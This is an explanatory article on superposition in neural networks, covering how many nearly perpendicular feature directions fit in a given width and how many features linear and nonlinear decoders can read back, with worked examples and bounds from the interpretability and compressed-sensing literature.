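# Representation Dimension, Superposition and the Capacity of Neural Networks

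## What do dimension, feature and capacity mean here?

A neural network processes text, images or sound as lists of numbers. Each layer takes in a list and computes a new one. The length of a list is its dimension, which is a few hundred or less in small networks and in the thousands in large language models. A common claim is that the longer lists give these models room for vastly more concepts. The 2025 essay *LLMs and Beyond* makes a strong version of this claim. It says that the concepts one could clearly tell apart in 4,096 dimensions, a size that Meta's Llama models use, far outnumber the synapses in a human brain.

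That claim can be true in one sense of "capacity" and false in another, because researchers use the word for several different quantities.

### Activation vectors and width

A layer consists of neurons, each of which produces one number for a given input. Together these numbers form the layer's *activation vector*, which Quanta Magazine (2026) compares to a snapshot of activity in one brain region. The number of entries in this vector is the layer's *width*, written d. The network's *parameters* are the trained numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. They stay the same from one input to the next, while the activation vector changes.

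The simplest scheme gives each concept its own axis. In an example from *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), the width is 3, and [1, 0, 0] stands for "Cat" and [0, 1, 0] for "Dog", which leaves one axis for a third concept. Under this scheme, a network of width d can hold at most d concepts.

Language models already depart from the scheme at their input. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a vector called its *embedding*. (Search systems also use embeddings for whole documents and queries.) Guha puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and typical widths at 768 to 8,192, so there are far too few axes for each token to have its own.

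Most current language models are transformers, in which every token position carries a vector through all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain roughly 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

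### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". The letter m stands for the number of features. Nothing forces a feature to lie along an axis. It can have any direction in the space, and the *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent many concepts in just this way. In symbols, the activation vector h for an input is approximately

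h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

where each w is a *feature direction* (a list of d numbers) and each f is the strength of that feature in the input. If a text is in French and mentions a dog, the network adds the French direction and the dog direction, each scaled by its strength. The one-concept-per-axis scheme is the special case in which every w is an axis.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet using *sparse autoencoders*. These are networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Such directions also responded to the same concept across languages and in images, and amplifying them changed the model's output in the expected way.

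The weak form of the hypothesis is that some concepts are linear, and the strong form is that all of them are. Researchers have reported counterexamples to the strong form in some models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an argument about particular linear features needs only the weak form.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng split the hypothesis differently in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. *Linear representation* means that the network adds features to the activation vector as directions. *Linear accessibility* means that a linear operation can recover them. The first does not guarantee the second, and much of the disagreement about capacity comes from treating them as the same.

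There is also no agreed definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and tentatively adopts one, that a feature is something a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. The lack of an agreed definition makes concepts hard to count, because m depends on whether "dog", "brown dog" and "brown dog in a French novel" are one feature or three.

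### Overlap, interference and decoders

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, whether or not they line up with the axes. Any direction added to a full set of d must overlap with at least one of them.

If the third axis in the three-number example stands for "River", a fourth feature, "is in French", might point evenly between the three axes, at about [0.58, 0.58, 0.58]. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a French text about none of the three subjects, the readings for Cat, Dog and River should all be 0, but each is 0.58. This error is called *interference*, and it comes from other active features whose directions overlap with the one being read.

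How much it matters depends on how many features are active at once, a number written k. When k is much smaller than m, the features are *sparse*. Most concepts are irrelevant to most texts, so sparsity is a natural assumption for language, and what Templeton and colleagues found fits it. Their learned lists contained between about 1 million and 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token. (The directions are estimates of the model's features, so this is not a direct count.)

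A *decoder* is any procedure that reads feature values from an activation vector. A linear decoder takes weighted sums of the vector's entries and may add a constant. A nonlinear decoder can do more, such as discarding every reading below a threshold.

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap while keeping the features recoverable. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, make this precise with two conditions on a set of features:

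1. Each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, so that their dot product is not zero.
2. A single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a tolerance ε.

The tolerance here limits the reading error. Prieto and colleagues measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and the second condition asks for at least 1 − ε. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the letters. Both Prieto and colleagues and Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features and m for the width, the reverse of the usage here.)

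The two conditions can hold for a few features in a space with many dimensions, so they do not determine how much a network gains. Shi and colleagues measure that gain by counting the recoverable features per dimension. This number cannot exceed 1 if the features' directions are all perpendicular.

The smallest example stores two features in a single number. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores the first minus the second, so the two features have opposite directions. A nonlinear decoder reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, which it reads as both being absent. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.89 when p is 0.1 and about 0.99 when p is 0.01.

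The best linear decoder scores exactly 0.5 no matter how rare the features are. The same stored number can therefore hold two usable features or none, depending on the decoder and how much error is acceptable. A poor score from a linear decoder also does not show that a feature is missing.

Interference can sometimes help. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text, and found that when related words overlap, the presence of one can help in reading the other correctly, as "December" does for "Christmas".

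### Why a polysemantic neuron is not proof

Researchers came to the idea of superposition partly by trying to explain why many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would explain this, because a network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features. But polysemantic neurons can also appear without superposition.

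Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a two-neuron layer, at [1, 0] and [0, 1], so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to about [0.71, 0.71] and [−0.71, 0.71]. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and rotating back recovers both feature values exactly. There is no interference, so the first condition fails, and the layer still holds two features in two dimensions.

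Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the model's behaviour. The stream's individual entries therefore have no special meaning, and we learn little from whether one of them looks polysemantic.

Shi and colleagues list further reasons for caution. Polysemantic neurons appear even in small models with spare dimensions. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction show coherent-looking patterns about as often as those that most strongly activate a real neuron. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition. Testing for superposition requires examining the feature directions and what a decoder can recover from them.

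### Where the idea came from

The central trade-off has been known since at least 1986, when Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* contrasted local representations, with one unit per entity, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They showed that units with broad, overlapping responses can represent a feature more accurately than the same number of narrowly tuned units, but only when the features present at one time are relatively sparse. If too many are present, the pattern no longer shows which ones are there. They noted that perpendicular patterns would remove this interference, but would also remove the automatic generalisation from one item to similar ones that made distributed codes attractive.

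Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s, offers a way to find such structure by describing each piece of data as a sum of a few elements from a learned list. Work on compressed sensing later showed when a decoder can recover a sparse list of values from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to word embeddings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but a standard embedding gives it one vector. They argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, with more weight on the more frequent senses. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two known "senses", retrained the embeddings, and compared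 the new vectors with the predicted sums. With 10 merged pairs, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even with 30,000 pairs, when merged words made up about 90% of the vocabulary.

About 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions could describe the embeddings, with at most five used per word (m ≈ 2,000, d = 300 and k ≤ 5 in the notation above). The directions covered topics more than exact senses, and the last one or two assigned to a word were often wrong.

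In 2022 Elhage and colleagues turned to the activations inside networks. They acknowledged that the idea was not new, but they added a direct demonstration in small networks trained on artificial data whose true features they knew in advance.

### Five meanings of capacity

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that are called capacity or come up in discussions of it. Five broad senses of capacity matter for the effect of width.

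| Sense of capacity | What one counts | What one must fix besides the width |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fit | Directions whose overlap with one another stays below a limit | The largest overlap allowed |
| Features a decoder can read back | Features whose values one decoder recovers from the activation vector | The type of decoder, the number of active features k, and the reading error allowed |
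| Groupings a linear readout can separate | Ways of sorting a set of inputs into two groups with one weighted sum and a cut-off | The number of inputs and how they lie in the space |
| Functions a network can compute | New features that later layers can work out from the stored ones | The family of functions, the number of layers and the number of parameters |
| Bits of information | Distinguishable states of an activation vector, or information held in the parameters | The numerical precision and the amount of noise |

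Each of these can grow with width, but not necessarily at the same rate, and a large value in one row does not imply a large value in another. Shi and colleagues note that results that seem to conflict often hold for different decoders, inputs or error limits.

The comparison with synapses in *LLMs and Beyond* belongs in the first row because it rests on a limit for how much any two directions may overlap. It doesn't specify a decoder or how many features are active, so it could hold even if a network can read back, or compute with, far fewer concepts than the space has directions for.

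## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space?

In the simplest sense, capacity is the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space. A direction here is a vector of length 1, so the overlap between two directions, their dot product, is the cosine of the angle between them.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a weighted sum of such directions equals the zero vector, its dot product with any one of them must be 0. That dot product is also the direction's weight, because all the other terms vanish, so every weight must be 0. No direction is therefore a combination of the others, and at most d vectors in the space can have that property.

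The limit is much higher if small overlaps are acceptable. Directions are nearly perpendicular at tolerance ε if the overlap between every pair is between −ε and ε. At ε = 0.1, every pair is between about 84 and 96 degrees apart. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with d. Later work showed that the directions don't need to be arranged carefully, because random ones usually work.

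### How much two random directions overlap

Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, uses symmetry to derive the typical overlap between a fixed direction and one drawn uniformly at random. Rotating the whole space does not change the overlap, so we can assume the fixed direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first entry of the random vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, 1/d. The root-mean-square overlap is therefore 1/√d.

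In three dimensions this is 0.58, so random directions usually overlap a good deal. At d = 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full distribution, in which the probability density of an overlap ρ is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((d − 3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so all overlaps from −1 to 1 are equally likely. At d = 4,096 it is above 2,000, so overlaps far from 0 almost never occur.

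### From one pair to thousands of directions

A large set contains many pairs, and even a rare large overlap will turn up somewhere if there are enough of them. Garg and colleagues give a short proof that balances the two effects. They build each direction by flipping d coins and making each entry 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is the number of entries where they agree, minus the number where they disagree, divided by d. A standard bound on coin flips, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

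chance that one pair overlaps by more than ε ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1 this is about 2.6 in a billion.

A set of m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair fails is no greater than the sum of the chances for all the pairs, a step known as the union bound. It is therefore below m² exp(−dε²/2). As long as this number is at most 1, there is some chance that no pair fails, so a suitable set must exist. Solving for m gives the largest set that the argument guarantees:

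m = exp(dε²/4)

A set one-tenth of this size succeeds at least 99% of the time. The table gives the guaranteed number at ε = 0.1. Its example models come from a list in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025).

| Width d | A model with this width | Typical overlap, 1/√d | Guaranteed directions at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | BERT (large) | 0.031 | 13 |
| 4,096 | Llama 2 7B | 0.016 | 28,000 |
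| 8,192 | Llama 2 70B | 0.011 | 780 million |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 | 0.009 | 22 trillion |

Because the width is in the exponent, doubling it squares the count and tripling it cubes the count. The tolerance matters even more, because the exponent contains its square. Doubling ε has the same effect as making the space four times as wide. At d = 4,096, the formula gives 13 directions for ε = 0.05, 28,000 for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain are usually in the hundreds of trillions, so by this count the comparison in *LLMs and Beyond* fails at a tolerance of 0.1 and holds at 0.2. (The value 0.1 is a round number, though it is near the top of the range that Guha estimates from the embedding matrices of most larger models.)

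For random directions the formula is close to exact. Cai and colleagues found that when m grows exponentially with d, so that ln(m)/d stays at a constant β, the largest overlap approaches √(1 − e^(−4β)). In every row of the table β is 1/400, which gives a largest overlap of 0.0998. Fitting many more directions without exceeding 0.1 therefore requires a method other than random choice.

### Careful arrangements do much better

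The formula is a guarantee for random directions, not a maximum, so the first row of the table can give only 13 directions at d = 1,024 even though the 1,024 axes are all exactly perpendicular to each other.

We can easily add directions that are nearly perpendicular to the axes. The vector whose 1,024 entries are all 1/32 has length 1 and overlaps each axis by only 1/32. Changing the signs of its entries in the right patterns gives a second complete set of 1,024 vectors like it, all perpendicular to one another.

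Kerdock codes, a type of error-correcting code, give many more directions. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) explains that they correspond to d/2 + 1 complete perpendicular sets, where any two directions from different sets overlap by exactly 1/√d. The construction works when d is a power of 4. It gives 513 sets, or 525,312 directions, with no overlap above 0.032 at d = 1,024, and 8.4 million directions with no overlap above 0.016 at d = 4,096. For a tolerance of 1/√d, the random formula guarantees only e^(1/4), or about 1.3, directions at any width.

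However, these arrangements depend on the exact width. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) includes a proof that at most three such sets exist when the width is 4 times an odd number. This limit applies at d = 1,028, just four dimensions more than 1,024.

A computer search can be run at any width. Luisto tried sampling directions at random, projecting perpendicular directions down from a larger space, and pushing directions apart in small steps. The best set of 8,000 directions at d = 1,024 had a largest overlap of 0.071, compared with roughly 0.18 expected for 8,000 random directions.

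Guha ran a similar optimisation at widths from 32 to 4,096, with between 2,000 and 32,000 directions, and found that the results fit

m ≈ d · exp(dε²/1.29)

with an average error of about 8%. The factor d in front makes sense, since the first d directions need not overlap at all.

This formula only describes how well one optimiser did, although Guha treats it as an upper bound on the number of directions. At d = 1,024 and ε = 1/32, it gives about 2,200 directions, while the Kerdock construction has more than 200 times as many. Extrapolating far beyond the tested range is also risky, because a small error in the exponent becomes a huge error in the count.

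### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Discussions of superposition often attribute the abundance of directions to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about distances. Take any m points, in a space of any dimension, and a distortion δ between 0 and 1. The lemma guarantees a linear map into d dimensions that multiplies the squared distance between any two of the points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, provided that

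d > 8 ln(m)/δ²

The constant, 8 here, differs between proofs. The number of dimensions required does not depend on the original dimension, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. In Luisto's example, 10,000 images with a million pixels each fit into about 7,000 dimensions at δ = 0.1, and 10 million images require only about 13,000.

Applying the map to the origin and the unit vectors along the m axes of an m-dimensional space gives m nearly perpendicular directions. Because the origin is included, the map roughly preserves the vectors' lengths as well as the distances between them. These determine the dot products through the identity 2u·v = |u|² + |v|² − |u − v|². After the new vectors are rescaled to length 1, no two overlap by more than 2δ/(1 − δ). The number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with d, as the coin-flip argument also showed. Svozil warns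 against multiplying the two exponential factors, since both come from the same geometric fact.

At the widths of real models, the lemma guarantees far fewer directions than the direct argument. Keeping overlaps below 0.1 requires a δ of about 0.048. At d = 4,096, the lemma with the constant 8 then guarantees only two directions, compared with 28,000 from counting random directions. Luisto found the same weakness at d = 768, where even a looser δ of 1/6 guarantees only 13. The lemma's guarantee is weaker because it has to hold for every possible set of points, while here we need only one set of nearly perpendicular directions.

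The lemma also sets no maximum on the number of directions, and it doesn't show that training a neural network would find them. It approximately preserves distances between the points it is applied to, but an activation vector is usually a sum of several feature directions and so isn't one of those points. Garg and colleagues therefore call the lemma suggestive and look elsewhere for their bounds.

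### Limits on every arrangement

An obvious way to look for a maximum is to give each direction its own patch on the surface of a sphere and count how many patches fit. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, Luisto got about 10¹³⁴. The same method gives about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly perpendicular directions, where the right answer is 768, so it is useless here. It overestimates because patches on a high-dimensional sphere leave most of the surface uncovered. In 2025 Luisto described the exact maximum as out of reach, because the problem is closely related to sphere packing, which mathematicians had solved in only a few dimensions.

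Linear algebra gives a better limit. Write the overlaps of m directions in an m-by-m table, with a 1 on the diagonal for each direction's overlap with itself. Such a table has m eigenvalues, numbers that describe how much it stretches vectors along its m principal directions. They have three useful properties:

- They add up to m, the sum of the diagonal.
- None is negative, and at most d are above zero, because the directions lie in d dimensions.
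- Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table.

If d numbers add up to m, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to m/d, and it is then m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves

total squared overlap ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

where each pair counts twice. The table has m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average. This gives the Welch bound:

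largest overlap ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

Shi and colleagues illustrate the minimum total with five directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction overlaps two others by 0.31 and the other two by −0.81. The squared overlaps add up to 1.5 for each direction and 7.5 for all five, which is the minimum, 5 × 3/2. Moving the directions can shift overlap from one pair to another, but the total cannot fall below 7.5.

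The largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.81, while the Welch bound is 0.61. No arrangement of five directions in a plane reaches the bound, because among any five lines through a point in a plane, two are at most 36 degrees apart. The total can also be minimal when some directions coincide. For four directions in a plane, the minimum total is 4, and two copies of each axis achieve it.

As m grows, the Welch bound rises and levels off near 1/√d, which is also the typical overlap of random directions. No large set can therefore have a much lower root-mean-square overlap than a random one, but a careful arrangement can avoid the rare pairs with large overlaps. The Kerdock directions do this almost perfectly, since their largest overlap at d = 1,024 is within 0.1% of the Welch bound.

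But since the Welch bound never exceeds 1/√d, it cannot limit the number of directions at a larger tolerance such as 0.1. For that, Garg and colleagues turn to a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003. It concerns tables with ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than ε everywhere else, and it limits how low the rank of such a table can be. A table of overlaps has rank at most d, so for ε between 1/√m and 1/2 the theorem gives

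m ≤ exp(C · dε² · ln(1/ε))

for some constant C. Apart from this constant and the factor ln(1/ε), which is 2.3 at ε = 0.1, the exponent is the same as in the guarantee for random directions. At a fixed tolerance, then, the largest possible number of directions grows exponentially with the width and no faster. The extra factor is not just a weakness of the proof. Without it, the limit at ε = 1/√d would be the same at every width, and the Kerdock construction has more than d²/2 directions there.

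### Directions that fit may not be usable together

Every count above is based on the overlap between pairs of directions, but a network usually has many features active at once. At a tolerance of 0.1, ten active features of strength 1 can together add an error of up to 1 to the reading of an absent feature, making it look fully present. These errors often partly cancel, however.

Counting only nearly perpendicular directions can also be too strict. Svozil points out that heavy overlap between two features may do little harm if nothing needs to recover them together.

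Spreading the directions as far apart as possible does not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which meet the Welch bound exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it is when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

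## How many features can be read back from one vector?

Later layers must identify which features are active from a single activation vector, so a space with room for billions of directions can still be of little use to a network. How well this works depends on the type of decoder, the number of active features k, and whether the decoder must handle every combination of features or only typical ones.

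### Signal plus interference

A linear decoder reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation vector h with a list of d numbers bᵢ, the feature's *probe vector*. Because h is a sum of feature directions, the reading is a sum too:

bᵢ·h = fᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) + Σⱼ fⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ), where j runs over all the other features

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. The simplest decoder uses each feature's own direction as its probe. Since the directions have length 1, the signal then equals fᵢ, and any error in the reading is interference.

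Only active features contribute, so the interference has at most k terms. If no overlap exceeds μ and no strength exceeds 1, the interference is at most kμ, and it comes close to that only when nearly all the terms have the same sign. With random directions, the terms have random signs and partly cancel. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the typical interference at √(k/d) in *The Ball and the Box*, but note that it grows in proportion to k if someone who knows the directions picks the active features to maximize it.

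With a million random directions at d = 4,096, ten active features of strength 1 typically shift a reading by about 0.05. If the active features were the ten that overlap most with the probe, they would together shift it by about 0.7, enough to make an absent feature look present.

### Combinations that no decoder can tell apart

A better decoder can remove some errors, but others are already in the activation vector. The previous section's three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show both kinds of error. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats the directions as red, green and blue, and a colour as a mixture of between 0 and 1 of each.

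If red alone is active at strength 1, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. Many networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. This gives exactly the right answer here, and does so for red at any strength. If red and green are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so applying ReLU gives the right colours at half their strength. A more sophisticated decoder can still find the true strengths, because no other mixture of at most two colours produces the same vector.

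When all three colours are active, no decoder can reliably recover their strengths. White cancels to zero, the same vector as black, as in the previous section. A dark red with strength 1/3 also produces the same vector as a salmon pink with red at 1 and the other two at 2/3. If strengths could be negative, decoding would fail even with two active colours, because every point in the plane would be both a mixture of red and green and a mixture of red and blue.

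Every input with at most k active features has its own activation vector if no combination of 2k or fewer feature directions adds up to zero. This is because if two different inputs shared a vector, subtracting one from the other would give such a combination. Any d + 1 directions in d dimensions have a combination that adds up to zero, so d must be at least 2k when strengths can have either sign.

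In principle, hardly more than that is needed. Donoho and Tanner (2005) point out in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that 2k + 1 random measurements determine the strengths, however large m is. Finding the strengths is hard, because in general the decoder has to try one set of k features after another. For ten active features out of a million, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ possible sets.

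### Sparse optimisation

*Compressed sensing*, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho established in 2006, replaces this search with a problem that computers can solve efficiently. Of the lists of strengths that would produce the activation vector, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the colour example, adding the same amount t of all three colours leaves the vector unchanged, so the candidates for the dark red vector are (1/3 + t, t, t). The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so the decoder correctly picks dark red over salmon.

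By the classical theorem, suitable directions exist at a width of order k log(m/k), and this decoder then recovers every list with at most k nonzero strengths exactly. The usual condition on the directions is *restricted isometry*. For every sufficiently sparse list of strengths, the squared length of the activation vector must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of the squared strengths. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the condition has to cover lists with 2k nonzero entries. The difference between two inputs with k nonzero strengths each can have that many, and covering it ensures that two different inputs never produce the same activation vector. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability.

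Donoho and Tanner worked out the constants for random directions when m is much larger than d. Recovery succeeds for nearly all combinations of k features once d exceeds about 2k ln(m/d), and for every combination once it exceeds about 2e·k ln(m/(d√π)), where e is 2.718. With this decoder, recovering every combination therefore takes less than 3 times the width needed to recover nearly all of them. The factor is much larger for a linear decoder.

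### What one fixed linear map needs

Sparse optimisation solves a new problem for each activation vector. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum with the same weights every time, so it can only read features linearly in one step. Garg and colleagues study this problem under the name *linear compressed sensing*. They ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of probes to read each of m features to within ε, whichever k features are active and whatever their strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order k² log m is sufficient and a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

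The proof of sufficiency is short. Use each direction as its own probe and choose random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k. The interference from k active features is then below k · ε/k = ε. Putting ε/k into the previous section's formula for random directions gives

d = 4k² ln(m)/ε²

The square appears because the overlaps must shrink in proportion to k, and halving the permitted overlap takes four times the width.

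Proving necessity is harder, since the argument has to rule out every choice of directions and every choice of probes. It assumes that the width is too small and constructs an input that some probe reads wrongly:

1. Put the responses bᵢ·wⱼ in an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each feature must be readable when it alone is active. The rank of the table is at most d.
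2. Alon's theorem says that a table of low rank with such a diagonal must have a large entry elsewhere. Apply it to the smaller table for any group of m/(4k + 1) features. Every such group turns out to contain two features where the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/k.
3. Link every two features that interfere in this way. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, gives the smallest number of links that leaves no group of that size without one. The cheapest arrangement divides the features into fully linked clusters of about 4k + 1 members, which gives each feature about 4k links. Each link stands for a large response by at least one of its two probes, so at least one probe responds strongly to 2k or more other features.
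4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active at strength 1, they push the reading of an absent feature past ε.

Applying Alon's theorem once to the whole table would give a single bad pair, and so a bound of only order log m. The k² comes from finding many features that all disturb the same probe.

An older limit, similar in form but different in meaning, applies to guarantees based only on the largest overlap between features. These guarantees stop working at about √d active features, because the Welch bound keeps that overlap near 1/√d or above when m is much larger than d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this the square-root bottleneck. In sparse optimisation, the bottleneck is a weakness of the proof, and proofs that use restricted isometry avoid it. For a fixed linear map, Garg and colleagues' lower bound shows that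 the bottleneck is real, apart from logarithmic factors.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical network width, 4,096, lies between the two. Both estimates omit constant factors. Donoho and Tanner's formula, which covers every combination of active concepts, raises the nonlinear figure to about 2,900, still below 4,096. Nobody has a sharp constant for linear recovery, so 20,000 is better read as an indication of scale than as a requirement.

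### Probes that differ from the feature directions

Errors depend on how a feature's probe overlaps with the *other* features' directions. Because the probes can differ from the feature directions, crowded directions don't always cause errors, which makes the lower bound harder to prove.

Suppose the direction for "cat" is [1, 0] and the direction for "happy" is [0.6, 0.8]. They overlap by 0.6, so using each direction as its own probe would mix some of one feature into the reading of the other. The probe [1, −0.75] responds to "cat" with 1 and to "happy" with 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The probe [0, 1.25] does the reverse, so the two probes together read both features perfectly.

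With two features in two dimensions this is ordinary algebra, but Garg and colleagues show that something similar works in superposition. They start with nearly perpendicular directions. Adding 3 times one fixed vector to each gives the feature directions, and adding 3 times another fixed vector to each gives the probes. (Other multiples also work.) Any two feature directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probes, while a feature's direction and its own probe are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The readings are still accurate at a width of order k² log m, although the constant in the proof is 256 times larger.

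This geometry depends on long vectors. If all directions and probes must have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe must line up with its own feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

The distinction between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of weights to detect features and another to rebuild the activation vector. People have disagreed about which set gives a feature's "true" direction. In Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has both vectors, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

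### What a threshold can and cannot fix

Neurons in real networks add a constant, called a bias, to their weighted sum and then apply an activation function such as ReLU. This can make the readout much more accurate, depending on the measure of accuracy.

Shi and colleagues consider uncorrelated features with equal variance. Their bound implies that a linear decoder reading m such features from a d-dimensional vector can explain, on average over the features, at most a fraction d/m of the variance, no matter how sparse the features are. That is why the best linear decoder for two features in a single number scored exactly 0.5. For a million features at d = 4,096, the limit is 0.4%.

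But suppose ten features are active at a time, each with strength 1. Each feature is then present in one input out of 100,000, so its variance is only about 0.00001. The interference in its reading has a variance of about k/d, or 0.0024, which is roughly 240 times larger. Yet the typical error is only about 0.05, which is small compared with the strength of an active feature. A threshold at 0.5 therefore removes nearly all of the interference and raises the score from almost 0 to almost 1.

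A threshold does not remove the k² requirement, however. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to features that are either present or absent, where each reading only has to land on the correct side of its own cut-off. If a probe is scaled to respond to its own feature with 1, its cut-off must be below 1, or it would miss the feature when it appears alone. If the layer is too narrow, the earlier argument finds k other features that each raise the reading by more than 1/k. Together they raise it above 1, so the probe reports its feature as present when it is absent. An increasing activation function doesn't change which of two readings is larger, so it cannot separate cases that the weighted sum puts in the wrong order.

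The limit depends on the network storing features as a sum of directions. Li and colleagues describe a different code that needs only 2k numbers for k active features. It assigns each feature a different whole number and stores the coefficients of the polynomial formed by multiplying (y − l)² over every active feature l. The polynomial's value at y = i is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not. For a fixed i, this value is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so a linear probe with a threshold can read any feature, whichever others are active. But the code needs high precision, because with ten active features out of a million, a coefficient can have 120 digits, and the calculation must still distinguish 0 from 1.

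### Decoders that take several steps

A decoder can also exceed the linear limit by reading the vector more than once. It takes linear readings, keeps the strongest, subtracts what those features contribute to the activation vector, then repeats the process on the remainder. Each round reduces interference from the features already found. Several standard algorithms for sparse optimisation work roughly like this, and a network with several layers could in principle do the same.

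These decoders must be given the feature directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much that matters on artificial data, leaving certain combinations of features out of training. A step-by-step decoder with the true directions recovered the new combinations almost perfectly at every size they tried. Sparse autoencoders, which read the features in a single step and also have to learn the directions, did much worse. A performance gap remained when the step-by-step decoder used the autoencoders' learned directions, because many of those directions were badly wrong. Finding the directions may therefore be a bigger obstacle to interpreting a network than using them to read the features.

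In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) added repeated reading to sparse autoencoders. On the image model CLIP, 16 rounds raised the explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76. They did not help on the language model Qwen3-4B, although a variant that subtracts one feature at a time preserved the model's predictions better than a single step did.

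### Typical combinations need far less width

The k² bound guarantees accurate readings even for the worst possible set of active features. Vompa requires only that, for a set of k features fixed before the directions are drawn at random, all the readings are accurate with high probability.

The interference then has the typical size of √(k/d) given above, and the chance that one reading is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this chance over all m features and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

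d = 2k ln(2m/δ)/ε²

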